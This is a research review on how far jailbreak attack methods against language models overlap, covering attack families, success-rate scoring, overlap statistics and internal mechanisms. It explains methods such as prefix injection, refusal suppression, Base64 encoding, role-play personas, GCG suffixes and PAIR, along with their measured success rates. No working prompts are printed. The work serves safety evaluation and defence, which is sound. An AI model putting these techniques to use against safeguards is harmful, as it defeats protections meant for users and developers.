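# Overlap among jailbreak and adversarial attack methods on language models

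## Jailbreaks, attack families and how success is scored

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Users of ChatGPT wrote the first widely known jailbreaks by hand in the months after its release. Jailbreaking has since become a research field, and *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 attack methods published from 2023 onwards.

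Attack methods look very different from one another. Some wrap the request in a story, some encode it in a cipher, and some append a string of characters that is meaningless to a human reader. It is much less clear whether they succeed for different reasons. Two prompts that look nothing alike may exploit the same gap in a model's training, in which case one fix could stop both.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

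A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing, some of it harmful. Its developers then train it further on conversations. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Developers can teach refusal at either stage, and a few examples can teach much of it.

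Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with safe refusals. The two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then refused over 90% of harmful test prompts, and the smallest refused over 75%. The models also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones (a typical example is asking how to "kill" a computer process). In Lu and colleagues' explanation of both results, training a model to give an answer to one prompt makes that answer more likely on other prompts, roughly in proportion to how similarly the model processes them. Refusal therefore spreads to new harmful requests and to harmless lookalikes. It presumably spreads less to harmful requests unlike any in the training set, so such requests are one plausible way to jailbreak a model.

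*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) separated the stock apology in a typical refusal from the reason that follows it, and found that the apology led models to rely on superficial cues. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching refusal on three models, and found that the training method, not only the data, changed how the models compute a refusal.

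Some developers have moved away from training models to either comply fully or refuse, which is how OpenAI trained o3. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 by scoring each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then rewarding the product of the two scores. An unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, while a cautious partial answer can still get a substantial reward. A model trained this way may reply at length to a harmful request without revealing anything harmful, so the absence of a refusal does not prove that a jailbreak worked.

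### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and fine-tuning

A request is the harmful question or task in its plain form. An attack is a function T that turns a request P into a jailbreak prompt T(P), which is the text the model receives. The model M answers with a response R = M(T(P)), and a judge J examines R and returns success or failure. In Xu and colleagues' definition, the judge compares R with P and not with T(P), because an attack may disguise the request so heavily that the prompt no longer reveals what the attacker wanted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use nearly the same set-up but also count attacks that leave the wording alone and change the system's configuration, such as how it samples answers.

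People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, and the software developer Willison (2024) was already complaining about this in a blog post. In a prompt injection, an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user because the model fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted input. In *SoK*, a survey of injection attacks, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) point out that the two categories overlap and neither contains the other. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection, but it breaks only the shop's rules and elicits nothing that the model's developer trained it to refuse. A role-play prompt sent directly to a model, with no application around it, can be a jailbreak without overriding anyone's instructions.

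Fine-tuning is another way to get the same harmful output. The attacker retrains the model, which changes its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and can remove its refusals altogether. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) raises the possibility that stock refusals are easy for a model to learn and equally easy for later training to overwrite. Xu and colleagues exclude fine-tuning attacks, and Chouldechova and colleagues set them aside as needing a different framework. Excluding them also makes sense when studying overlap, because two jailbreak prompts can be tested on the same unchanged model, whereas fine-tuning produces a new one.

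### The main attack families

An attack family is a group of methods that change the request in a similar way. Seven families cover most of the literature:

- Role-play and persona attacks set the request in a fiction, or ask the model to answer as a character who has no rules.
- Persuasion attacks keep the request in ordinary language and surround it with reasons to comply.
- Encoding and translation attacks rewrite the request in a cipher, a computer encoding or a language that safety training covered thinly.
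- Optimisation attacks use automated search to find a suffix, or sometimes a whole prompt, that makes a compliant answer more likely.
- Random perturbation attacks make many small, arbitrary changes to the request and try each variant in turn.
- Model-refined attacks have a second language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly in response to the target's answers.
- Multi-turn escalation attacks approach the request gradually over a conversation.

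Eight named attacks recur in the research on overlap. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, whose suffixes often work on models other than those used to find them. In *AutoDAN*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) sought to generate prompts automatically that still read as normal text, because simple filters catch gibberish. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) showed how effective it can be to retry a prompt many times with random changes. The descriptions of PAIR, TAP and LAA below follow *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

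| Attack | Family | How it produces a jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) | Optimisation | Searches for a suffix that makes an agreeable opening to the answer more likely, guided by gradients, which estimate how each change to the text would affect the output |
| LAA | Optimisation | Starts from a prompt template and improves a suffix by random search |
| AutoDAN | Optimisation | Recombines and mutates handwritten jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm |
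| Best-of-N | Random perturbation | Scrambles letters and capitals at random until a variant succeeds or the attempts run out |
| PAIR | Model-refined | Has an attacking model revise the prompt according to a judge's score for each answer |
| TAP | Model-refined | Works like PAIR, with an added evaluator that discards unpromising prompts |
| Crescendo | Multi-turn escalation | Opens with harmless questions and builds on the model's own replies |
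| Bijection learning | Encoding | Teaches the model an invented code during the conversation, then uses that code for the request |

Other authors draw the boundaries differently: Xu and colleagues put GCG and AutoDAN in one category, and Chu and colleagues put them in two.

### Scoring an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of requests on which an attack succeeds within a stated number of attempts. If an attacker may try each request up to K times, then

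ASR = (requests with at least one success in K attempts) ÷ (all requests tested).

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) stress in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that ASR is measured per request, not per response, so an ASR means little without K, the number of attempts per request. If each attempt on a request has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, ninety attempts raise that chance to about 60%, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Best-of-N relies on this effect, and its random changes to the request make the answers more varied. Hughes and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of requests when they asked each one once in plain form, 41% when they tried 100 perturbed versions of each, and 78% when they tried 10,000.

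A run is one execution of an attack, with its own random draws. These affect the prompts the attack generates, the answer the model samples and sometimes the judge's grade, so even an identical prompt can succeed in one run and fail in the next. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted prompts that had already worked, only about 20% of the new answers were harmful.

The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a success. The crudest rule searches the response for stock refusal phrases and records a success if it finds none. A stricter judge is a language model with a written scoring guide. Chu and colleagues counted a response as a success only if GPT-4 judged that it did more than rephrase or translate the question, answered as the attacker wanted, and contained at least some of the requested content. This procedure agreed with the majority view of three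 human annotators on 94.84% of 640 responses.

StrongREJECT, another scoring guide, gives a refusal zero and rates any other answer from 1 to 5 for how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is. The final score is (s + c − 2) ÷ 8, which runs from 0 to 1. Nguyen and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a success. Shared benchmarks try to make results comparable by using the same judge throughout, and *JailbreakBench* (2024) uses Llama-3-70B for every entry on its leaderboard. The choice of scoring method can greatly change the measured success rate. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, translation into rarely spoken languages had an average ASR of 96.0% when scored by refusal phrases and 2.7% when scored by StrongREJECT criteria.

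### Why equal success rates can hide different weaknesses

Even a perfectly measured ASR doesn't show which requests an attack broke. Suppose a tester tries two attacks on the same ten requests, and each breaks five. Attack A breaks requests 1 to 5. The table shows two possible results for attack B, with a cross marking each broken request.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
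| Attack A | × | × | × | × | × | | | | | | 50% |
| Attack B, identical set | × | × | × | × | × | | | | | | 50% |
| Attack B, wholly different set | | | | | | × | × | × | × | × | 50% |

Suppose attacks A and B each break five of ten requests. If they break the same five, using both still breaks only 50% of the requests, but if they have no successes in common, together they break all ten. This combined share is called union coverage, and the degree to which two attacks succeed on the same requests is their outcome overlap. Real cases fall in between, and some overlap arises by chance. If each attack broke five of the ten requests at random, they would share 2.5 on average. Very high attack success rates (ASRs) also force overlap. Two attacks that each break 90% of requests must both succeed on at least 80% of all requests.

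Overlap between attacks matters for defence. Xu and colleagues warn that two attacks with similar ASRs might exploit fundamentally different vulnerabilities and so need different defences. Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks against eight defences and found that no defence stopped every attack. However, even lightweight defences completely stopped the group that contains AutoDAN and LAA, which they attribute to similar patterns in prompts developed from handwritten seeds.

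The overlap among attacks also determines how much a safety test can prove. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 different sequences of 50 tokens, so no tester can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Studies try a handful of methods. Nguyen and colleagues used eight, and Xu and colleagues benchmarked 13. If attacks largely exploit the same weaknesses, a model that withstands eight of them will probably do well against a ninth. Otherwise, its results on those eight are little help in predicting how it will do against another.

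### Looking inside the model

Researchers also study the model's internal computation, because counting the requests on which an attack succeeds cannot show why it worked. Two attacks might succeed on the same five requests only because the model's defenses are weakest there, and still work in different ways.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which updates every list, partly using information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model uses the result to predict the next token, adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Llama-3-8B, a small open model that appears in many of these experiments, has 32 layers.

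An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. In Llama-3-8B it has 4,096 entries, so researchers treat it as a point in 4,096-dimensional space and can measure the distance and direction from one activation to another. Many experiments read the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. This is a sensible place to look because the first token of an answer largely determines whether the rest will be safe, according to earlier work cited by Lu and colleagues. To see which way an attack moves activations, a researcher can record them for a set of plain requests and again after the attack has rewritten those requests.

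A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as upcoming refusal, from an activation. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained its probe on activations from harmful prompts that the model had refused and from harmless prompts, discarding the surplus from the larger group to make the two equal in size. The probe may therefore partly detect harmful subject matter, which can remain when a successful jailbreak removes the refusal. An accurate probe also does not establish that the model uses the information the probe finds. To test that, researchers have to alter the activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

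## What counts as a separate attack and as the same weakness

Researchers need to identify the weaknesses before they can say that two jailbreaks exploit the same one. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two weaknesses, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and later classifications still build on them.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attack can make these goals conflict. In prefix injection, the attacker asks the model to begin its answer with a cheerful, agreeable sentence. That instruction looks harmless, so a model trained to follow harmless instructions complies. A refusal would then be a very unusual way to continue the text, so the model's training on ordinary writing makes it more likely to answer.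 In refusal suppression, the attacker forbids the phrases that models normally use to refuse.

Mismatched generalisation arises because a model sees far more varied text in its initial training than in its safety training. It may learn to read Base64, which encodes data as plain characters, without ever seeing a refusal of an encoded request. It can then understand and answer an encoded request that its safety training hasn't taught it to refuse. Wei and colleagues put ciphers, translation, synonyms, the splitting of sensitive words and requests for unusual output formats in this category.

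Some attack families fit this scheme better than others. Role-play belongs mainly under competing objectives, and encoding and translation mainly under mismatched generalisation. GCG is harder to place because its suffixes are meant to make the model begin by agreeing, as prefix injection does, but are also gibberish that safety training is unlikely to have covered. Multi-turn escalation builds on the model's own earlier replies, which suggests competing objectives, but Xu and colleagues attribute its success partly to safety data that consist mostly of short, single-turn exchanges.

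*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) adds a third weakness, a lack of robustness on harmful topics that safety training covers with too few examples. On these topics, small changes to a prompt can get past the model's refusals. The taxonomy also needs a "mixed" category for attacks that combine at least two weaknesses. A topic that training missed differs only in degree from one that it covered thinly, and outsiders can rarely inspect the training data to check.

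### The 2023 experiments

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including a control that sent each request unchanged, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their main set contained 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. The researchers graded the answers by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate. All three models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

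| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| Prefix injection with only a greeting as the opening | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Refusal suppression with its rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 for both request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 for the request only | 9% | 0% |
| Base64 for the answer only | 6% | 3% |
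| Best role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Largest combination of simple attacks | 94% | 81% |
| Any of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

Wei and colleagues tested altered versions of prefix injection and refusal suppression to see whether the specific wording mattered. It seemed to, although the difference between 22% and 6% is only seven successes versus two, each out of 32 requests. The models were also proprietary, so the researchers could confirm their explanations only indirectly, from the models' behaviour.

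The Base64 results make the two failure modes harder to separate. Encoding the request is the standard example of mismatched generalisation, but the attack worked far better when the model also encoded its answer. Wei and colleagues suggest that whether the model refuses depends partly on what it has already written, a property that prefix injection also exploits.

The last row of the table, which Wei and colleagues called an adaptive attack, gives the union coverage of 28 attacks. It represents an attacker who can choose a different method for each request, but it is a poor measure of overlap. On GPT-4, the largest combination alone broke 30 of the 32 requests, so the other 27 attacks could add at most two.

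### Four senses of overlap

Two attacks can overlap in at least four senses:

- They use the same tactics, such as role-play or encoding. Researchers judge this by reading and labelling the prompts.
- They break the same requests, which is outcome overlap.
- They produce the same internal change. One way to check is to compare their jailbreak vectors, the average changes in activations that each attack produces.
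- The same repair stops both. Researchers can protect a model against one attack and then test it against the other.

These senses can come apart. The table gives a hypothetical pair of attacks for each combination of two senses.

| What the attacks share | What they do not share | Hypothetical pair |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | Requests broken | Two role-play attacks, one featuring a chemist and the other a burglar. Each works only on requests that suit its character. |
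| Tactics | Internal change | Two translations. In a language the model reads poorly, its activations carry no sign of harm. In a language it reads well, the sign of harm is present but refusal is weaker. |
| Tactics | Repair | Two ciphers. Training the model to refuse requests in one cipher leaves the other working. |
| Requests broken | Internal change | A cipher that conceals the harm and a role-play that leaves it in plain view. Both break the same weakly guarded requests. |
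| Requests broken | Repair | Random misspellings and a persuasive appeal. A spelling corrector placed before the model stops only the misspellings. |
| Internal change | Repair | A gibberish suffix and a role-play that weaken refusal in the same way. A filter for gibberish stops only the suffix. |

In Wei and colleagues' data, two attacks that share tactics appear to succeed on the same requests only about as often as unrelated attacks would. They ran their three best attacks on a further 317 requests. On Claude v1.3, the role-play prompt never worked, while two combinations of simple attacks, one of which is the other with extra components added, succeeded on 87% and 89% of requests. At least one attack succeeded on 99%, so both combinations must have succeeded on about 77% (87 + 89 − 99). Two unrelated attacks with the same success rates would also share about 77% by chance (0.87 × 0.89).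 The longer combination failed mostly because Claude refused, while the shorter one failed mostly because the answer was off topic or showed that Claude had not understood.

For a defender, the most important kind of overlap is whether one repair stops both attacks, but this depends heavily on the repair. A filter that blocks harmful answers might stop both a cipher and a role-play, which would show only that both lead to harmful answers. A narrower repair is more informative. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. They report that every role-play attack on the model failed, though one such prompt has a 9% success rate in their table, and that the model refused even a harmless request framed as role-play. Base64 and refusal suppression still worked on some requests. Wei and colleagues class both refusal suppression and role-play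 as exploiting competing objectives, so the repair for role-play did not fix that whole failure mode.

### Shared causes and shared final steps

Two attacks may produce the same internal change for different reasons. Similarly, a leaking washing machine and a damaged kettle lead can both trip a house's safety switch. The two events look identical at the switch. Replacing the kettle lead would not fix the leak, but changing the switch would affect both cases.

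A cipher and a role-play could be related in the same way. The cipher might keep the model from recognising that the request is harmful, while the role-play might leave that recognition intact but make the character unlikely to refuse. Both attacks would end in weaker refusal, but from different causes. Two ciphers that both kept the model from recognising harm would share the cause as well.

Two attacks may have different causes even if both stop working when researchers restore refusal late in the model's computation. A better test is to restore something earlier, such as the model's recognition of harm, and check which attacks then fail.

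*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes jailbreaks as acting at several stages of a model's processing. Some supply a misleading context, some disguise the intent and some steer the choice of words, but all suppress refusal. This description comes from the paper's review of attack methods, not its experiments.

Xu and colleagues report that in an early layer, the activations for successful jailbreak prompts formed a separate cluster for each attack. In a deep layer, all the jailbreak prompts lay in one region, well away from harmless prompts. This pattern would fit a final step shared by the attacks, but the comparison was with harmless prompts, so the shared region might reflect harmful subject matter rather than weakened refusal.

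Attacks may also converge before the final step. Prefix injection asks for an agreeable opening in ordinary English, and GCG searches for gibberish that produces one. Both then rely on the model to continue as it began. Zhou, Sun and Meng say in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* that a model that writes one token at a time is poor at correcting what it has already written, a weakness they call prefix dependency. If they are right, a model that could stop and reconsider after an agreeable opening would resist both attacks.

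### Why attack families are hard to separate

Shared tactics might seem the easiest kind of overlap to establish, but even here researchers disagree about how to sort attacks. Xu and colleagues use seven types and file each attack under its "dominant" mechanism. Zhou and colleagues sort 43 methods by four vulnerabilities and allow several labels for each. Besides prefix dependency, their vulnerabilities are:

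- Out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data used in safety training.
- Implicit patterns, which are human-like habits learned from common text, such as deferring to authority.
- Attention dilution, in which other material draws the model's processing away from the harmful part of a prompt.

The two schemes group the same attacks quite differently:

| Attack | Type in Xu and colleagues | Vulnerabilities in Zhou and colleagues |
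|---|---|---|
| CipherChat (holds the conversation in a cipher) | Model-specific flaw | Out-of-distribution, attention dilution |
| FlipAttack (reorders the text) | Shuffling | Out-of-distribution, attention dilution |
| PAIR (revises prompts with another model) | Model-generated | Implicit pattern, attention dilution |
| PAP (persuades) | Human-designed strategy | Implicit pattern, attention dilution |
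| ReNeLLM (rewrites the request and nests it in another task) | Human-designed strategy | Out-of-distribution, implicit pattern, attention dilution |
| GCG (optimises a suffix) | Search guided by model signals | Implicit pattern, prefix dependency |

Xu and colleagues classify CipherChat and FlipAttack as different types of attack, but Zhou and colleagues give them identical vulnerability labels. PAP and ReNeLLM are the same type in the first scheme but have different sets of labels in the second. Researchers who tested all six attacks could therefore claim to cover five types under the first scheme or four combinations of vulnerabilities under the second.

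Assigning several labels to an attack avoids an arbitrary choice of the dominant mechanism, but a label that applies to most attacks does little to distinguish them. Zhou and colleagues' table lists at least two of the four vulnerabilities for 31 of the 43 methods, and it lists implicit patterns for 34. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no principled way to determine how much each mechanism contributes to an attack's success.

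People who write jailbreaks by hand mix tactics too. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, had 48 master's students attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, in two-hour sessions. The students produced 1,364 dialogues, of which 185 succeeded. The researchers then labelled the tactics by hand, using seven families:

| Family | Dialogues | Successes | Success rate |
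|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (misleading or escalating material in the conversation) | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload (distraction or excessive complexity) | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation (claims of special access) | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |

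Two other groups did not belong to any of the families. Triggers that earlier researchers had found by automated search succeeded in 12 of 51 dialogues (23.5%), and requests with no special technique succeeded in 7 of 110 (6.4%).

Most dialogues needed more than one label. The family counts add up to 2,296, far more than the number of dialogues, and the successes add up to 311 although only 185 dialogues succeeded. A single success can therefore raise the rates of several families. This makes the families look more alike than they would if the students had used each one alone, and five of the seven rates fall between 11% and 15.1%. A family's average can also hide large differences between the methods in it. Incremental poisoning, which escalates over several turns, succeeded in 12 of the 36 dialogues where students used it alone, or a third. The rest of the data poisoning family succeeded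 in 22 of 162, or about 14%.

The rates don't allow a fair comparison between families, because students chose their own tactics and the nine tasks varied in difficulty. On one task, getting the model to break an arbitrary restriction, 48% of attempts succeeded. That task and two others, which asked students to extract a secret word or parts of the system prompt, are also closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking as defined here.

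Researchers can't leave out composite attacks to make the families cleaner, because composites are often the most effective attacks. The largest combination in Wei and colleagues' tests joined prefix injection, refusal suppression, Base64 and several other tactics. Giarrusso and colleagues treat DAN, a well-known role-play prompt, as a composite of fiction and conflicting goals, and it succeeded in 7 of 22 dialogues. If a composite and a plain cipher succeed on the same requests, the cause may be the encoding they share or another component that also works on those requests. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the components one at a time, as Wei and colleagues did with Base64.

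### How the choice of attacks fixes the answer

Average overlap also depends on which attacks a study includes. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models to see how much worse jailbroken models perform on difficult questions. They took the attacks from a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, from professional testers and from published research. Ciphers were used in 19 of the 28. The study did not measure overlap, but an average across its collection would depend heavily on how much the cipher attacks overlap with one another.

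A collection of 28 attacks, 19 of them ciphers, has 378 pairs. Of these, 171 (45%) compare two ciphers, another 171 compare a cipher with something else, and only 36 (10%) involve no cipher. If any two ciphers had an overlap of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and every other pair had an overlap of 0.2, the average over all pairs would be 0.47. If the collection contained only one cipher and the same nine other attacks, the average would be 0.2, even though nothing about the attacks or the model had changed.

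A large share of ciphers can also distort the result, since a cipher may fail simply because the model cannot read it. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear answers to 91% of Base64 prompts. Two ciphers that a model cannot read will fail on the same requests, which counts as strong overlap on some measures even though it reveals nothing about the model's safety training.

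Collections drawn only from published research have a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues point out that new methods often build on influential earlier ones, so they are not independent samples. Their collection of 43 methods includes GCG and two direct descendants, AmpleGCG and Faster-GCG. Counting all three as separate attacks gives extra weight to whatever they have in common.

One remedy is to average the overlap within each pair of families, then average across those pairs, so that a family of 19 ciphers counts no more than a family of two role-plays. The result still depends on how the researcher defines the families. Another option is to drop the families and describe each attack as a mixture of smaller skills from a common dictionary. Reporting the overlap for every pair of attacks is simpler and lets readers regroup the results under whichever classification they prefer.

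## Whether different attacks break the same requests

Researchers can use several measures to express the overlap between two attacks' successes as a single number. The same results can look like strong overlap on one measure and weak overlap on another, which matters when reporting the overlap for every pair of attacks.

### Five measures of outcome overlap

Suppose a researcher tries attacks A and B on the same n requests. A breaks a of them, B breaks b, and both break c. These counts are enough to calculate four measures of overlap. The last column gives their values when A breaks 40 of 100 requests, B breaks 50, and both break 30.

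| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | Of the requests that either attack broke, the share that both broke | c ÷ (a + b − c) | 0.50 |
| Phi correlation | Agreement beyond chance, from −1 to 1, with 0 for unrelated attacks | (nc − ab) ÷ √(a(n − a) × b(n − b)) | 0.41 |
| Conditional success | B's success rate on the requests that A broke | c ÷ a | 75% |
| Union coverage | The share of all requests that at least one attack broke | (a + b − c) ÷ n | 60% |

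Another option is to run each attack several times and correlate the per-request success rates. If A succeeds in a share x of its runs on a given request and B succeeds in a share y, the correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²),

where each sum runs over all requests, and x̄ and ȳ are the average rates.

The Jaccard index ignores requests that neither attack broke, whereas phi counts them as agreement. If the researcher added 100 requests that no attack could break, the Jaccard index in the example would stay at 0.50 but phi would rise from 0.41 to 0.58. Real test sets contain such items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which analysed 192 models on 5,255 items from safety benchmarks, found many that nearly every model passed or nearly every model failed.

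Conditional success depends on the direction of the comparison. In the example, B succeeds on 75% of the requests that A broke, but A succeeds on only 60% of those that B broke. The 75% is also hard to interpret without B's success rate on the requests that A failed to break, which is 33%. Union coverage does not show how the successes are divided between the attacks, since a union of 60% could come from two attacks that each break a different 30%, or from one attack that breaks 60% and another that adds nothing.

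Correlating two attacks' success rates across requests uses more information than a single yes or no for each request, but it ignores how high the rates are overall. An attack that works 2%, 4% and 6% of the time on three requests correlates perfectly with one that works 20%, 40% and 60% of the time. Rates estimated from a few runs are noisy, which lowers the correlation unless researchers correct for it.

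Counting a request as broken after any success in many attempts can hide large differences between attacks. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests with two attacks: Best-of-N, and a fixed code prompt that embeds the request in a program for the model to complete. On an undefended Llama-3.1-8B, Best-of-N broke 89% of requests and the code prompt broke 95%, so at least 84% of requests were broken by both. But a single attempt succeeded 11% of the time with Best-of-N and 50% of the time with the code prompt.

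### Comparing attacks of different strength

Two attacks are statistically unrelated if one breaking a request does not change the probability that the other breaks it too. If unrelated attacks break a and b of n requests, they will still both break about ab ÷ n of them by chance. The Jaccard index does not correct for this chance overlap, so it rises with attack success rate (ASR) even when the attacks are unrelated.

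| ASRs of the two attacks | Jaccard if unrelated | Highest possible Jaccard | Highest possible phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% and 24% | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 53% and 69% | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 17% and 69% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

A Jaccard index of 0.43 would therefore be strong evidence of overlap for the weak pair in the first row but no evidence for the pair in the second.

Phi is zero for unrelated attacks whatever their ASRs, but its maximum is below 1 when the ASRs differ. In the last row, phi would be only 0.30 even if the stronger attack broke every request that the weaker one breaks. A reader could easily mistake that for weak overlap, but the stronger attack's conditional success rate on those requests would be 100%.

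Overlap estimates from small test sets are uncertain. With 100 requests, phi for two unrelated attacks falls between about −0.2 and 0.2 in 95% of experiments, and with 50 requests the range widens to about ±0.28. If papers published a, b, c and n for every pair of attacks, readers could calculate any of the four count-based measures and compare it with the value expected by chance.

### Union coverage for PAIR and bijection learning

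Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, studied overlap among variants of the same attack. Researchers usually report an attack's ASR for one configuration or a few, and Maple and colleagues argue that this understates how many requests an attacker could break by trying others. They propose reporting union coverage across all tested variants, together with a Variant Sensitivity Measure:

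VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) ÷ best ASR.

A VSM of 0 means every variant did equally well, while a value near 1 means the best variant did far better than the average one.

The experiment used 100 requests from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, and a classifier released with HarmBench judged the answers. PAIR's three templates tell the attacking model to rely on role-play, logical argument or endorsement by an authority, respectively. Each template was run with one, two or three rounds of refinement, which gave nine configurations for each of two small open models.

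The last column below, which is not in the paper, gives the union that three independent attacks with the same ASRs would reach on average, calculated as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃).

| Model and rounds | Role-play | Logic | Authority | Reported union | Union if unrelated (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 1 | 19% | 17% | 24% | 48% | 48.9% |
| Mistral-7B, 2 | 42% | 31% | 47% | 75% | 78.8% |
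| Mistral-7B, 3 | 53% | 55% | 69% | 88% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 1 | 28% | 31% | 35% | 66% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2 | 53% | 56% | 61% | 88% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 3 | 61% | 64% | 75% | 93% | 96.5% |

Across all nine configurations, the VSM was 0.425 on Mistral-7B and 0.312 on Qwen3-0.6B. Most of this comes from differences in the number of rounds. Using only the three-round results lowers the VSM to about 0.14 and 0.11, so the choice of template alone affected the ASR much less. The VSM also doesn't measure overlap, because three variants with given ASRs have the same VSM whether they break the same requests or entirely different ones.

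Maple and colleagues also tested bijection learning, which teaches the model an invented code. They varied how many letters the code changes and how many examples the model sees, giving 36 configurations on each of three models. The final column is again calculated from the published ASRs.

| Model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Reported union | Union if unrelated (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
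| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% | 96.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% | over 99.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% | 64.2% |

The high VSMs partly reflect the choice of configurations. On Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 configurations never worked, and each of these lowers the mean. The best result on every model came from a group of six configurations whose code, by the paper's definition, leaves all 26 letters unchanged. Their "encoded" request is therefore presumably still readable English, preceded by a varying number of examples. For this group alone, the VSM on Mistral-7B is 0.19.

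### Does a large union mean that variants are complementary?

Maple and colleagues infer that variants are complementary, meaning that they succeed on different requests, because the share of requests broken by at least one variant (the union) is well above the best single variant's attack success rate (ASR). This is true of the successes they recorded, since the union can exceed the best ASR only if another variant broke a request that the best one missed. But the gap does not show that the variants have different strengths, because attacks whose successes were unrelated to each other would also produce one.

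With one round of PAIR on Mistral-7B, the union could have ranged from 24%, if the strongest template had broken every request that the others broke, to 60%, if no two templates had broken the same request. The reported 48% is almost exactly what unrelated attacks would produce. All six PAIR unions are below the figure calculated for unrelated attacks, whereas templates that tended to succeed where the others failed would push the union above it. The differences are small, and some may be due to chance, but they suggest slightly more overlap than unrelated attacks would have. On Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.1-8B, the unions for bijection learning are 11 and 21 percentage points below the calculated figures, which suggests considerable overlap among the variants.

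These comparisons do not show which pairs of templates overlap. One pair of PAIR templates might overlap strongly while another overlaps less than expected by chance, leaving the three-way union close to the calculated figure.

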